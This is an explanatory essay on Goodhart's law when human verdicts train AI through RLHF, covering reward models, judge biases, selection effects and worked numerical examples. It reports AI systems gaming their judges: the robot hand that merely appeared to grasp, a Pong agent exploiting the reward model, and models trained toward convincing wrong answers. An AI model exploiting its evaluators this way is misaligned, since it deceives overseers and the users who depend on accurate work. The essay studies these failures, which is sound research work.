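# Goodhart's law when a person's judgement of success is the reward signal

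## Background: Goodhart's law and the person who gives the reward

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once someone optimises it. AI developers run into it when they train a system on a person's judgement of its performance, because that judgement is also a measure. In an early case, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They showed people pairs of short video clips of the hand's movements, asked which clip came closer to the goal, and trained the hand on the answers. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) reports that the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

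The human judges, whose assessments served as the reward, saw a flat picture from one viewpoint. In such a picture, a hand closed around an object can look the same as a hand in front of it. The judges preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so training produced more of them. This could happen without the system trying to fool anyone, because training made movements more frequent if they happened to look right. The researchers fixed this fault by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which let the judges estimate depth. OpenAI doesn't say how many judges were fooled, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

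### From monetary policy to a general adage

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they increasingly targeted the quantity of money. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, dates the British change of approach to 1971. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property crash might have weakened any of them, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had targeted, as he recalled in an encyclopedia entry reposted on a central banking blog as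 *Goodhart's law* (2018).

Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". By his own account, this was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. The wording most people know came two decades later, from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) cited Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, and rephrased the line as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

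The version that says every target ruins its measure is stronger than Goodhart's original, and probably too strong. A post on the Back of Mind blog, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, points out that Goodhart himself advised on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting, so he is unlikely to have believed this. He wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse under pressure, and did not specify how much pressure it takes or which regularities collapse.

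A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the one they want. All proxies are somewhat inaccurate, but Goodhart's law concerns proxies that stop tracking the goal once someone optimises them. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is inaccurate, but a person can still use it to find the warmest room in a house. Steele (1999), *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives an example where the proxy fails. Sales of wedding rings in April correlate with weddings in June and, let us suppose, with births a year or so later. If a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. Steele stresses that the correlation was never spurious, but it depended on how people behaved when nobody was using ring sales to control births.

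Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen and argue that how serious the problem is depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high values of its target.

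The robot hand fits the definition. At the start of training the system moved at random, and clips that looked more like a grasp probably did usually show the hand nearer to the object. By the end, looking like a grasp was no longer a reliable sign of grasping. This could have happened without the judges becoming any less careful, because the clips they were judging had changed.

### Why developers ask a person at all

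In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In this loop, only the reward carries information about what the developer wants.

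Someone training an AI to play a video game can use the score as the reward. Someone who wants a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg has no score and would have to write a formula based on the robot's sensor readings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues give both robot examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which sets out the method of learning from human comparisons of video clips. They warn that a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the person who wrote it.

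People can often recognise a result that they cannot define. The same researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. They also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, using terms such as backward rotation and height. The robot trained on that formula flipped too, but OpenAI describes the result as a lot less elegant. A robot can also learn without a formula by copying a human demonstration, but this doesn't work when nobody can give one, as with a robot whose many joints correspond to nothing in a human body.

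Human judges sometimes provide a better training signal than a game's own score. In Enduro, a racing game in which the player tries to overtake other cars, random exploration seldom gets past one, so a system that trains on the score has little to learn from. The judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the system that learned from them did better than a standard one that trained on the score. But in another game, Qbert, the system with human judges never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

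### Two ways to turn a person into a reward

A judge can supply the reward directly by watching each attempt and then pressing a button, giving a mark out of ten or clicking a thumbs-up. Christiano and colleagues say this takes too much human time to be practical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Even the backflipping robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice, at faster than real time, and a judge rewarding it directly would have had to watch all of it.

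The indirect way is to train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what the judge would answer, and to use it to provide the rewards. The judge then needs to look at only a small sample, which in the 2017 experiments was less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Feedback that looks direct to the person giving it may well take this route. In his course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Nathan Lambert says that OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, through a reward model, in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

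Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on human verdicts, usually through a reward model. A verdict is what the judge says about how well the system did, such as a rating, a comparison or a thumbs-up. The version that Christiano and colleagues built works as follows.

1. The policy acts, at first at random, and the computer records what happens.
2. The computer picks pairs of clips from the recording, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a judge. It favours pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, a rule of thumb that the researchers found made things worse on some tasks.
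3. The judge, who has read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, answers that the left clip is better, that the right one is, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell. An answer takes three to five seconds on average.
4. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.
5. The policy trains to obtain as much predicted reward as it can, which yields new behaviour for the judge to compare.

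All of these happen at the same time, and the loop repeats until the behaviour is good enough or the budget for judges runs out. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when giving marks.

The fourth step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The reward model assigns each moment of a clip a number, and the sum over the clip is its score, M. The chance that the judge prefers clip A to clip B is then taken to be

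P(A over B) = e^M(A) / (e^M(A) + e^M(B)).

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted probability that the judge prefers either one is 50%. If one clip scores a point higher, the probability that the judge prefers it is 73%, and with a three-point lead it is 95%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the judge's recorded answers as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

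Christiano and colleagues add one correction, assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when one clip is plainly better. This accounts for random mistakes, but not for cases where all the judges mistake the same badly placed hand for a grasp. Their answers are consistent, so the reward model will fit them as it fits any other consistent preference.

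OpenAI later carried the method over to text in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The policy is now a language model that writes candidate summaries, people choose the better of two, and their choices train the reward model that in turn improves the policy. A language model already writes fluently before any of this begins, and developers usually want to keep it from straying too far from that starting point. They therefore have it maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty:

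M − β × KL.

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the policy it started as, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Lambert calls this penalty the main way to limit over-optimisation in practice. Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without changing the policy, by selecting among its outputs. In best-of-n sampling, which OpenAI describes in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, the system draws n answers to a question and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger n applies more pressure.

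### True success, the verdict and the reward model

Three quantities are now in play. True success, V, is how well the system did by the standard that the judge means to report. The verdict, J, is what the judge does report. The reward model's score, M, is a prediction of the verdict. If all three are put on one scale, the total error of the reward splits into two parts:

M − V = (M − J) + (J − V).

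M − J is the reward model's error about the judge, and J − V is the judge's error about the world. Training raises M, but the increase can come from V or from either error.

The experiments of 2017 produced a failure of each kind. In one test, the judges stopped giving feedback while a system was still learning to play Pong. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the work, that the reward model then had to estimate rewards for situations on which it had no feedback, and could overestimate them. M drifted away from J, and the system ended up hitting the ball back and forth without trying to win the point, which no judge had asked for.

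In the robot hand example, the drift was between J and V. The judges approved the clips, so a reward model that predicted their approval was working correctly. When a judge mistakes a failure for a success, the result is a false positive, and a more accurate reward model will reproduce that error more closely rather than correct it.

The two faults therefore need different repairs. For Pong, continued feedback was enough. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people have to keep giving feedback during training, so that they see new behaviour as it appears. More feedback would not have fixed the hand, because judges looking at the same flat picture would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed it only by changing what the judges could see.

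The gap between M and J is easier to study, because a developer can always show a judge more outputs and compare the answers with the predictions. OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law treats the reward model as a proxy for human preferences. It notes that those preferences can also fail to measure what people care about, but sets that problem aside. Comparing J with V requires some way to assess V that doesn't depend on the judge. Christiano and colleagues had one for the Atari games, since they could look up the score they had hidden from the system. The backflip had no such score. They tested it by having a person watch the robot and say how well it had met the goal, so a mistake that the judges made during training could have passed the test as well.

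## What a person's verdict measures

A judge observes some of what happens, forms a belief about it, decides how good it is, and states a verdict. Each stage can contribute to the judge's error about the world, J − V.

Suppose a man asks an AI system how to rewire a lamp and then marks its answer out of ten. The instructions leave out the earth wire, so they would produce a lamp that lights up but is unsafe. An electrician who followed them to the end would give the answer 4. The judge only reads the text, though, and a careful person with nothing but the text to go on might give it 6. Its confident tone makes him believe that the system knows about wiring, which takes his mark to 8. He is also hungry and more irritable than he realises, so he values the answer a point lower than he would after lunch. Then, when he comes to give the mark, he adds a point to encourage the system. His verdict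 is 8, and the error splits into one part for each stage:

J − V = 8 − 4 = 2 (observation) + 2 (belief) − 1 (value) + 1 (statement).

The numbers are invented, but such errors are common. The and judges of the robot hand made an error of observation because they saw it from only one side. The online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* mentions that hunger affects people's moods without their noticing. It also describes a theme park visitor who spends 95% of the time in queues but whose memory of the visit is only about 30% queues. The visitor observes everything and still ends up with a distorted belief. Both examples come from everyday recollection, so the percentages are impressions.

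### Why more ratings help with only some errors

A developer who distrusts one judge can ask a hundred. Write the verdict of judge i as

J_i = V + b + e_i,

where b is an error that all the judges share and e_i is the error peculiar to judge i. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, they largely cancel when the developer averages the verdicts. Their typical size in the average of n verdicts is the typical size of one, divided by the square root of n. Say that individual errors are about 2 points and the shared error is 1 point. One verdict will typically miss V + 1 by 2 points, and the average of a hundred will miss it by only 0.2. But V + 1 is still the wrong number, and more ratings only make the developer surer of it.

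Hunger mostly contributes to e, since judges get hungry at different times. A confident tone contributes to b if it sways most readers the same way.

Taking a majority vote of judges' verdicts can be worse than averaging them. If each judge has a 40% chance of spotting a mistake, a majority of 101 independent judges will catch it only about 2% of the time. Voting amplifies whatever most judges tend to do, including overlooking mistakes.

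Developers can sometimes turn an error that raters share into a random one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recalls an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason. When people compare AI answers, developers can deal with this kind of bias by shuffling which answer appears on which side, as Wu did. Shuffling works because position has nothing to do with an answer's quality. It wouldn't work for a bias toward a confident tone, because tone is part of the answer itself, and training can make a confident tone more common.

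### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much a confident tone affects people's judgements of an answer. The researchers had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. They gave the same models hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for some answers and to be cautious and uncertain for others. Crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks, then marked whether each answer contained factual errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves.

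| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The researchers found them in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed errors in every group of answers, and their error counts ranked the groups in reverse order. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If they had missed the same share of errors in every group, a developer could still have used their marks to tell which group was most accurate.

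The researchers knew what they were testing for, and they concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. That might explain why they actually contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers found more errors in them.

The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which is less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers. Many of them probably went by how the answer sounded, since this takes much less time than looking things up. If so, better pay and more time would help, and Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and incentivised judges.

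In a separate experiment, one group of people marked ten types of error in a set of answers, and another group gave the same answers an overall score from one to five. Refusing a reasonable request was estimated to lower the score most, while factual errors and misreporting what was in the request lowered it much less. The smaller effect of these inaccuracies could be an error of value, if the scorers cared little about accuracy, or an error of belief, if they didn't notice the mistakes. The experiment can't separate the two, because nobody asked the scorers what errors they had seen.

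The stages may not be separate in the judge's mind either. Hosking and colleagues slipped in some answers that belonged to a different question. Judges rated these lower over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked them as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it affect their other ratings.

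### Popular teachers

Student ratings of teachers are verdicts that many people give independently, and universities use them in promotion decisions. They are hard to check because good students may choose good teachers, and teachers who mark generously may get better ratings.

Carrell and West (2010) avoided both problems in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* by studying the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students at random to professors for its compulsory courses. Everyone taking introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam, and each professor marks one question for all the students. Students must then take further courses that build on calculus, such as physics and engineering, even if they disliked it and plan to study history. The data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

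The economists estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' grades in the calculus course and, separately, on the same students' grades in the later courses. They then ranked the professors by each effect and by students' ratings of how effectively the professor helped them learn. The ratings had a correlation of +0.36 with the effect on calculus grades, but −0.31 with the effect on later grades. (A correlation of +1 means that two rankings agree completely, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.) The professor who ranked last for the effect on later grades was sixth best in the student ratings.

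The form also asked about the "amount you learned in the course". Professors who scored higher on this question tended to have students who did better in calculus and worse afterwards, though the link with later results was statistically weaker.

These ratings were averages over a professor's career, so random differences between students had a chance to cancel out. Even so, students of higher-rated professors tended to do worse in later courses. A plausible reason is that students give their ratings before they take those courses, when they can't yet tell how well they have been prepared. Professors see the exam for their own course in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that less experienced ones may stick closely to what it covers, while more experienced ones teach a broader understanding that doesn't raise exam scores.

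This evidence has limits. The effects are small. A professor who is one standard deviation better raises later achievement by about 5% of a standard deviation. Later grades are also only a proxy for learning. The economists mention that students who did badly in calculus might work harder afterwards to compensate, which would make their professors look better than they were. An earlier version of the paper, which covered all subjects, found only that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement. It seems safer to conclude that students couldn't tell which professors had prepared them well than that they reliably preferred the ones who hadn't.

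### Choices that people don't remember making

Even a judge who has seen everything relevant and holds no false beliefs could give an unreliable verdict if there is no stable preference behind it. Wu tested this using choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for another.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. People noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps and did not comment on the other 91% (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four.

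One participant compared a pair of answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, and chose the one that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

When people label data for training, the computer records their original click and nobody swaps it afterwards, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong. Labellers usually don't have to write explanations, and they can often see both answers throughout, which Wu acknowledges as a difference from the experiment. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and not objected, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps.

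The explanations give a more mixed picture. Wu used language models to sort them, with manual checks, according to which answer they seemed to describe:

- 42 of the 200 drew on the answer that the participant had rejected.
- 69 drew on the answer that the participant had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen.
- 71 were too vague to tell, along the lines of "Good response. I like it".
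- The remaining 18 pointed out the swap.

People still seemed to have their original reasons in mind about a third of the time, and they clearly defended the answer they had rejected only about a fifth of the time.

The pairs came from a public dataset that already had human labels, and Wu's participants agreed with those labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This low agreement is unrelated to the swaps and is perhaps more worrying for training.

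If preferences vary at random around a fixed point, averaging will cancel out the variation. Wu argues that they don't, because the wording of a question and the layout of the page push people's choices in consistent directions. Wu may well be right, and the stockings are a good example. But the swapping experiment doesn't establish this, since it measured whether people noticed a change, not which way their choices leaned.

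### Praise as a message

In the last stage, the person puts their judgement into words or numbers. On a rating form, they report how good something was. A person who trains a system by pressing a reward button may instead be telling the learner what to do. Similarly, a parent who says "well done" when a toddler takes a step roughly means "yes, like that, carry on", and isn't offering a reward for each step.

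A system trained by reinforcement learning, however, adds up its rewards and looks for behaviour that makes the total as large as possible. Say that a person wants a robot to walk to a door three steps away. The person gives +2 for each step towards the door and −1 for each step back, and the task ends when the robot arrives. Walking straight there earns

2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

Taking one step forward and one step back earns the robot 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves it where it started, so it can repeat the loop indefinitely. After seven loops it has earned 7, more than it would get for reaching the door. Researchers call a loop like this a positive circuit.

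The person judged each step correctly, praising steps forward and criticising steps back. The problem comes from adding up those verdicts as numbers when the person meant them as "yes" and "no".

Subtracting 1 from every reward would fix this case. Steps forward would then earn +1 and steps back −2, so each loop would lose a point and walking straight to the door would earn 3. The robot would walk to the door instead of looping forever. The two schemes might seem equivalent to the person, because in both of them a step forward is three points better than a step back. People who like to encourage learners will tend to pick the original scheme, which rewards looping.

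In the method of Christiano and colleagues, judges' comparisons of equally long clips can't show whether a loop should have a positive or a negative total reward. The reward model predicts which clip a judge will prefer using only the difference between the clips' scores, so adding a constant to the reward for every moment doesn't change the prediction. The developer has to decide whether the total should be positive or negative in some other way.

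Another fix is to make later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot is one step from the door. It can finish now and earn 2, or it can step back, step forward again and then finish. If each step of delay shrinks a reward to 80% of its value, the detour is worth

−1 + (0.8 × 2) + (0.64 × 2) = 1.88,

so the robot finishes. At 90%, the detour is worth 2.42, and since the same choice comes up each time it returns, the robot will pace in front of the door forever. The turning point is at about 82%. But at 80%, a reward 20 steps away counts for only about 1% of its value. A robot this short-sighted will ignore most goals that take a while to reach, unless someone praises it along the way.

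### Is there any success apart from judgement?

A verdict can be wrong only if success is something other than the judge's approval. If success were defined as whatever the judge approves of, J − V would always be zero, and Goodhart's law could never apply to verdicts. But under that definition, the robot hand succeeded at grasping when it moved in front of the object. The judges would surely have withdrawn their approval if they had seen it from the side.

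V depends on people more in some tasks than in others. Whether a mathematical proof is valid doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. A judge who approves an invalid proof is wrong, however many colleagues agree, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Human judgement matters only for secondary questions, such as whether the theorem was worth proving.

There are facts about what a medical treatment does, but they may take years to emerge and they involve chance, so good advice can precede a bad outcome. These facts also can't fully settle whether a treatment that gives a patient more years of life is better than one that gives fewer years with less pain, because that depends at least partly on what the patient cares about.

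It is hard to say what a poem's success could be other than a response in readers, but a reader can still get it wrong. Someone might admire a line without knowing that it was copied, or dismiss a poem when tired and love it a week later. People call these mistakes without supposing that the poem has a quality no reader could ever detect.

This suggests defining V, still in terms of human judgement, as the verdict the judge would give with more information and better understanding. The definition fits the lamp example, since the man would lower his mark if he knew about the earth wire. It also fits the rechecking by Hosking and colleagues, whose marks are more credible than the crowdworkers' because they answered the same question more carefully.

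It is hard to say how much more information the judge would need, and what kind of understanding. A person who reads ten books on ethics might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they read them. If so, the same judge has several better-informed versions who disagree with each other. Choosing among them requires judging which way of learning counts as an improvement, and people disagree about that too.

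More fundamentally, people may not have one set of true values for better information to uncover. On this view, values are part of how we describe people, who are complicated and inconsistent. Descriptions that attribute different values to a person could fit their behaviour about equally well. There would then be no hidden fact about which description is right, although people may still have preferences about how others should interpret them.

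The dialogue about biased ratings uses happiness as an example. People's reports during an activity don't match their memories of it very well, and enjoyment in the moment differs from satisfaction with life. One speaker isn't too worried, because a vast number of examples of happy situations might narrow the concept down enough, even if its edges stay fuzzy. The other speaker distinguishes a concept with fuzzy edges from a word that covers several different things. If Alice wants a "flurgle" and doesn't know whether that is a chair, a petunia or a volcano, Bob can't satisfy her by handing over a petunia. More examples would help with a fuzzy edge, but they wouldn't tell Bob which thing Alice wants.

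In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, Neth argues that Goodhart's law requires much less than a single true set of values. In the model Neth examines, the world has several features, more of each is better, and resources are limited. A proxy counts only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who introduced the model, proved that fully maximising such a proxy pushes every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to those features could go to one the proxy counts.

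Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where the true value is x + y. Neither can go below zero, and the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The highest achievable total is 6.64, with x and y both at about 3.32. If someone maximises happiness alone, x rises to about 4.25 and y falls to 0, for a total of 4.25. Whether this is worse than doing nothing depends on the starting point. From x = y = 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. From x = y = 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

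Neth then asks what has to be true about value for maximising a proxy to go wrong, and offers two conditions.

- **Minimal Balance:** in the best achievable states, at least one feature that the proxy leaves out is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy will then miss the best states. This assumes only that some states are best, and it doesn't require a ranking of the others.
- **Actual Balance:** some feature that the proxy leaves out is above its lowest level now, and every achievable state that reduces it to that level is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave things worse than they started. This assumes that states can be better or worse than each other, but nobody has to say by how much, and some pairs of states may have no ranking at all.

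Both results describe where maximising ends up in the long run, not how soon the harm begins. They also assume that the maximiser can keep trading one feature for another. Still, they partly answer the doubt about true values. If a person's values fit several descriptions, we can call one outcome worse than another when it is worse under every one. This leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked, which Neth's second condition allows.

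On any plausible account of what the man with the lamp wants, a lamp that might electrocute him is worse than one that won't. So a system that learns to write confident instructions that leave out the earth wire has failed him, even if other questions about his values are unsettled. Two good poems that divide their readers may have no such ranking. If a system learns to write the kind its judges happen to prefer, there may be no true success that it has missed.

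## How selecting on a verdict favours its errors

Judges mark some answers higher than they deserve and others lower. A process that keeps the highest-marked answers will therefore keep some because they are good and some because the judge overrated them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four forms of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect an interviewer who marks candidates on how well they would do the job.

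### Four ways to hire the wrong person

A firm interviews a hundred candidates and hires the one with the highest mark. This person is probably good at the job but probably also had some luck, such as questions that happened to suit them, so they will tend to turn out worse than expected from their mark. This is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable for any inexact measure.

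The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Write E for the judge's error, so that

J = V + E.

Suppose that V and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, V with variance 1 and E with variance s². J then has variance 1 + s². To predict V from J, look for a number k such that the remainder, V − kJ, has no correlation with J. The covariance of V with J is 1, because E is unrelated to V. The covariance of the remainder with J is therefore 1 − k(1 + s²), which is zero when k = 1/(1 + s²). For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so J carries no information about the remainder, and the remainder averages zero. The average true success of candidates with mark j, written E[V | J = j], is therefore

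E[V | J = j] = j / (1 + s²).

If s² = 1, a candidate with a mark of 4 has an expected true success of 2 and an expected error of 2. The candidate with the highest mark out of 100 will, on average, have a mark of about 3.5 and a true success of about 1.8. Out of 10,000, the mark rises to about 5.4 and the true success to about 2.7. Selecting from more candidates therefore widens the gap between the mark and true success, but the person selected is still better on average.

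Decision theorists call this gap the optimiser's curse. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if no single estimate is biased. If ten candidates are equally good and each mark has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest mark will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Worley (2019) notes in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* that people who accept any option above some bar, instead of looking for the best, are also disappointed more often than pleased.

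*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, treats this as the easiest form to correct, by using Bayes' rule to shrink each mark as in the formula above. Shrinking the marks corrects the firm's expectations, but it can change the candidates' order only if some marks are more reliable than others. For example, a candidate with a mark of 4 from an interviewer with s² = 1 has an expected true success of 2, while one with a mark of 3 from a more careful interviewer, with s² = 0.25, has 2.4 and is the better choice. Worley objects that people often don't know the distributions well enough to make the correction, and that using the wrong numbers adds its own bias.

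Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Fluent answers are a good sign among ordinary job candidates, but a candidate who answers every question perfectly may have practised in many other interviews because no employer has kept them for long. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a judge of computer programs might read short ones line by line but only skim long ones. If the judge gives the highest marks to the programs with the most features, selection will favour long programs, which the judge can't assess well.

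One speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* thinks the heart of Goodhart's law is that an approximation can be wildly wrong somewhere. He thinks one that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm. The other speaker isn't so sure. At 20 he set himself a daily page target and soon shifted to lighter books, which were quicker to read but not extreme in any way.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a sign of quality that doesn't produce quality. Candidates who know a lot tend to give longer answers because they have more to say, so the interviewer comes to see length as a good sign. A coach then teaches candidates to talk for longer, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of policies that train against a reward model, also uses the length of AI answers as its example. Manheim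 and Garrabrant reserve the term for cases where someone intervenes, as the coach does. A firm that picked the longest talkers among uncoached candidates would still get people who know more than average.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone other than the judge has a stake in the result. For example, a recruitment agency earns more commission on some candidates than on others, and it knows that the interviewer overrates confident speakers. It puts forward only the high-commission candidates who speak confidently. The interviewer then picks the best performer, unaware that the choice serves the agency's interests. The agency doesn't have to influence the interviewer, although an AI system in a similar position might also be able to change the judge's opinions.

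Sometimes the person who sets the measure creates the opponent. In colonial India, the story goes, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the bounty. Training on a verdict has the same structure, since the developer rewards approval. The robot hand wasn't an opponent, because nothing suggests it had any aim involving its judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats adversarial behaviour as unlikely in the models it tested in 2022, and warns that its results may no longer hold for models capable of it.

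### A judge who is right 82% of the time

Selecting on a verdict can help a great deal at first and then do great harm, as an invented example shows. A language model answers questions, and a judge approves or rejects each answer. At the start:

- 60% of the answers are correct, and the judge approves them with probability 0.90.
- 39.2% are plainly wrong, and the judge approves them with probability 0.28.
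- 0.8% are wrong but convincing, and the judge approves them with probability 0.98.

The judge is right about 82% of the time:

(0.60 × 0.90) + (0.392 × 0.72) + (0.008 × 0.02) = 0.822.

The developer trains the model to maximise J − β × KL, where J is an answer's probability of approval and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Let an answer have share p₀ at the start and share p after training. Giving it slightly more share improves the total at a rate of J − β(ln(p/p₀) + 1). At the best policy this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the model could gain by moving share from one answer to another. It follows that

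p is proportional to p₀ × exp(J/β).

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, derive the same exponential weighting. For β = 0.1, the weights are

- correct: 0.60 × e^9 = 4,862
- plainly wrong: 0.392 × e^2.8 = 6.4
- wrong but convincing: 0.008 × e^9.8 = 144

and the correct share is 4,862 / (4,862 + 6.4 + 144) = 97%. Other strengths of the penalty give very different results.

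| Penalty | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39.2% | 0.8% | 66% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 26% | 1.1% | 74% |
| β = 0.1 | 97% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 90% |
| β = 0.01 | 2.5% | 0% | 97.5% | 98% |

Weakening the penalty from 1 to 0.1 removes nearly all the plain errors, but weakening it again replaces nearly all the correct answers with convincing wrong ones. The correct share peaks at about 97%, near β = 0.12, and falls back below 60% by β = 0.02. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the approval rate would see steady progress.

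The reversal happens because the penalty sets how much a small difference in approval counts. When one answer's probability of approval is higher than another's by d, training multiplies the first answer's odds against the second by exp(d/β). Correct answers are 0.62 ahead of plainly wrong ones, so the factor is nearly 500 at β = 0.1. Convincing errors are only 0.08 ahead of correct answers, so their factor at β = 0.1 is 2.2, which matters little when they start out so rare. At β = 0.01 it is almost 3,000.

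The judge's 82% accuracy does not show this, because it is an average over the starting answers, and the convincing errors change it by less than one percentage point. A developer who checked the judge on 100 random answers would have a 45% chance of seeing no convincing errors.

A second judge approves correct answers with probability 0.70 and both kinds of wrong answer with probability 0.30, and so is right only 70% of the time. Training on this judge's verdicts gives 69% correct answers at β = 1, slightly worse than with the first judge, but 99% at β = 0.1 and almost 100% at β = 0.01. Under strong optimisation, the less accurate judge produces much better results because this judge approves correct answers more often than either kind of wrong answer.

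So the result depends on the judge approving convincing errors more often than correct answers, if only slightly. If the first judge approved both with probability 0.90, the correct share would rise to 98.7% and stay there. Errors could plausibly have this advantage. When crowdworkers checked AI answers for Hosking and colleagues, they found the fewest mistakes in the assertive answers, even though those contained the most. The example also assumes that training finds the best policy for each β, and real training may stop well short of it.

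El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found a similar reversal in a simulation. Their recommendation algorithm serves a user who gets used to whatever it shows. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and ranked them with a measure of satisfaction that underestimated this effect. Across all versions, the measure correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the version ranked first had a true score of 986, when the best available was 56,539. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a measure can correlate highly with true satisfaction and still rank a poor option first.

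### How common the largest errors are

In the interview formula, stronger selection always raised V. Whether this holds more generally depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline, and a light tail otherwise. The normal distribution has a light tail.

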